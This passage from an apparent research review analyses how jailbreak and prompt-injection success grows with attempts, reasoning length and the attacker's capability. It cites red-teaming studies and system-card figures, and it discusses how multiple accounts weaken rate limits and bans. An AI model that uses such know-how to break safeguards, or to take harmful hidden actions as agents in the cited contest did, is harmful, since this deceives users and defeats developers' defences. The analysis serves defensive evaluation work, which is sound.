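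Longer reasoning can make a model less safe if the attacker can read it. Wu and colleagues argue that each reasoning token then acts like another attempt in repeated sampling, with its own small chance of revealing something harmful. When they scored only the reasoning, the robustness of one 14-billion-parameter model to injected instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning budget grew. This scoring counts unsafe text in the reasoning even when the final answer is safe, so the result matters mainly when attackers can see the reasoning or the model uses tools while it reasons.

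*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that the benefit of longer reasoning varies so much because reasoning helps more when the components of an attack resemble the model's training data, so models that are already robust gain most. If this is right, longer reasoning adds to safety training but cannot replace it.

### When the attacker is weaker than the target

Attack success depends on the attacker's model as well as the attacker's budget. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. They removed the safety training from the attacker models, then ran four attacks, including PAIR and TAP, on 50 HarmBench requests with up to 25 attempts. For each pair, they kept the result of the best attack.

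They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and defined the capability gap δ as

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score).

For most targets, success followed a sigmoid in this gap. The median curve is

logit(ASR) = 1.73·δ − 0.79.

An attacker as capable as its target succeeds on 31% of requests. A capability gap of one unit in the attacker's favour raises this to 72%, and the same gap in the target's favour lowers it to 7%. Panfilov and colleagues assign a human attacker a score of 89.8%. From that score, the curve predicts that a human would succeed on 11% of requests against a target that scores 95%, and on 2% against one that scores 98%.

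This sigmoid plots success against the capability gap rather than the number of attempts, so it doesn't directly measure the exponent. If success also follows a logistic curve in the budget with slope m, as Howe and colleagues found for classifiers, then a one-unit change in the gap changes the budget needed for a given success rate by a factor of e^(1.73/m). This factor is about 6 for m = 1 and 32 for m = 0.5. Testing this would require measuring the same pairs at several budgets.

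Four of the 29 targets, the three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B, were far harder to break than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suggest this is because the Llama 2 models refuse too readily and Llama 3 8B received adversarial training. Later Llama models followed the general trend. Safety training can therefore protect a model well beyond what its general ability predicts, but developers did not always keep that protection in later releases.

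A better attack can also defeat a much stronger target. The best attackers in the study scored about 62%, and the median curve gives them only 5% success against a target that scores 85%. He and colleagues succeeded on 85% of requests against GPT-5 using a model with 7 billion parameters. They used different requests and a different judge, but their success was most likely higher because people designed most of the attack and the small model only had to rewrite requests. Panfilov and colleagues also found that stronger attacks moved their curve in the attacker's favour and made it steeper. Their forecast for human attackers assumes that attack methods change little.

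### Results for recent models by number of attempts

Most published results that show attack success by number of attempts concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads. In 2026, VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared four developers' safety documents and found that only Anthropic reported how success grows over repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score, and Google published no injection results for Gemini 3 models.

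| Model and test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, tool use | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use, no extra safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, general injection test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, general injection test | 15 | 2.0% |

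The Opus 4.5 figures, which The Decoder reported, rule out equal odds in every scenario. At 4.7% per attempt, 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time, but the measured rate was 63%. The figures are consistent with a ceiling on success. If 63% of the scenarios were vulnerable, with a 7.5% chance per attempt, and the rest were impossible, success would be 4.7% at 1 attempt, 34% at 10 and 63% at 100. A Beta curve that matches the results at 1 and 100 attempts gives 28% at 10, which is further from the measured 33.6%. The curve could therefore be about to flatten, even though the local exponent rises over this range, as noted earlier. A test at 1,000 attempts would distinguish the two models, because the Beta curve predicts about 84% success and the ceiling predicts 63%.

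VentureBeat took its figures for Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's February 2026 system card. Without safeguards, the attacker's failure rate fell as a power of the number of attempts, with an average exponent of 0.25 between 1 and 200 attempts. Safeguards doubled the failure rate at 200 attempts, from 21% to 43%. The data fit two explanations. The safeguards may have raised the failure rate without changing how quickly it falls, in which case the attacker would need about 15 times as many attempts to offset them, or they may have made some scenarios impossible, in which case more attempts would not help. The percentages also match 11 and 8 successes out of 14, which suggests that the test was small and that three scenarios account for the whole difference.

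The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the attack success rate in another Gray Swan test fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. When success is this rare, the rate is roughly the number of attempts times the average chance of success per attempt, p, so the average p fell to about a third. The drop provides almost no evidence about the exponent or a ceiling. For example, Opus 5's rate would reach 74% after 1,000 attempts if all scenarios were equally hard, but would stay at 2% if only 2% of scenarios were vulnerable.

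The same article reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios are a fair sample, fewer than about 2.3% of similar ones are vulnerable to the same attack at the same budget. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 is the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection.

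OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 are also low. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, written by OpenAI's automated attacker, succeeded about 0.05% of the time, and that instructions hidden in tools and other content succeeded 3.77% of the time. These averages are consistent with every curve in this dispute because they come without results at several budgets.

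Gray Swan also ran a contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent carried out a harmful action and hid it from the user. Success per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker would need 17 times as many attempts on the strongest model as on the weakest if the models differed only in success rate per attempt, but people also learn from their failures and choose which targets to pursue. The pooled rates therefore do not measure how success against any one model grows with attempts.

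### Rate limits and account bans

Rate limits and account bans are one reason He and colleagues measure budgets in target calls. A rate limit slows an attack but doesn't change the success rate after a given number of attempts. At 1,000 attempts a day, 10,000 attempts take ten days. A ban limits how many attempts each account can make. If Anthropic had closed each account after 100 attempts on a request, an attacker with one account would have broken 41% of the requests in the Best-of-N test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An attacker with 100 accounts could still have made 10,000 attempts on each request and reached 78%.

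Random bans work in a similar way. If each failed attempt has a probability r of ending the account, the chance of success before a ban is about p/(p + r). With r = 1%, this is about 50% for a request with p = 1%, and about 1% for one with p = 0.01%. For hard requests it is close to p/r, which is proportional to p, so the failure rate falls with the number of accounts with the same exponent as it did with the number of attempts. The attacker's budget is now the number of accounts, so the strength of the defence depends on how hard accounts are to obtain.

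These limits don't protect models whose weights are public, since anyone can run them privately. They also give little protection against prompt injection, because the user's account makes the calls and one poisoned web page can reach many users. Where limits do apply, they have less effect on attacks that need few calls. The combined attack by He and colleagues used an average of 7.19 calls per request on GPT-5, so a ban after 20 calls would hardly have affected it.
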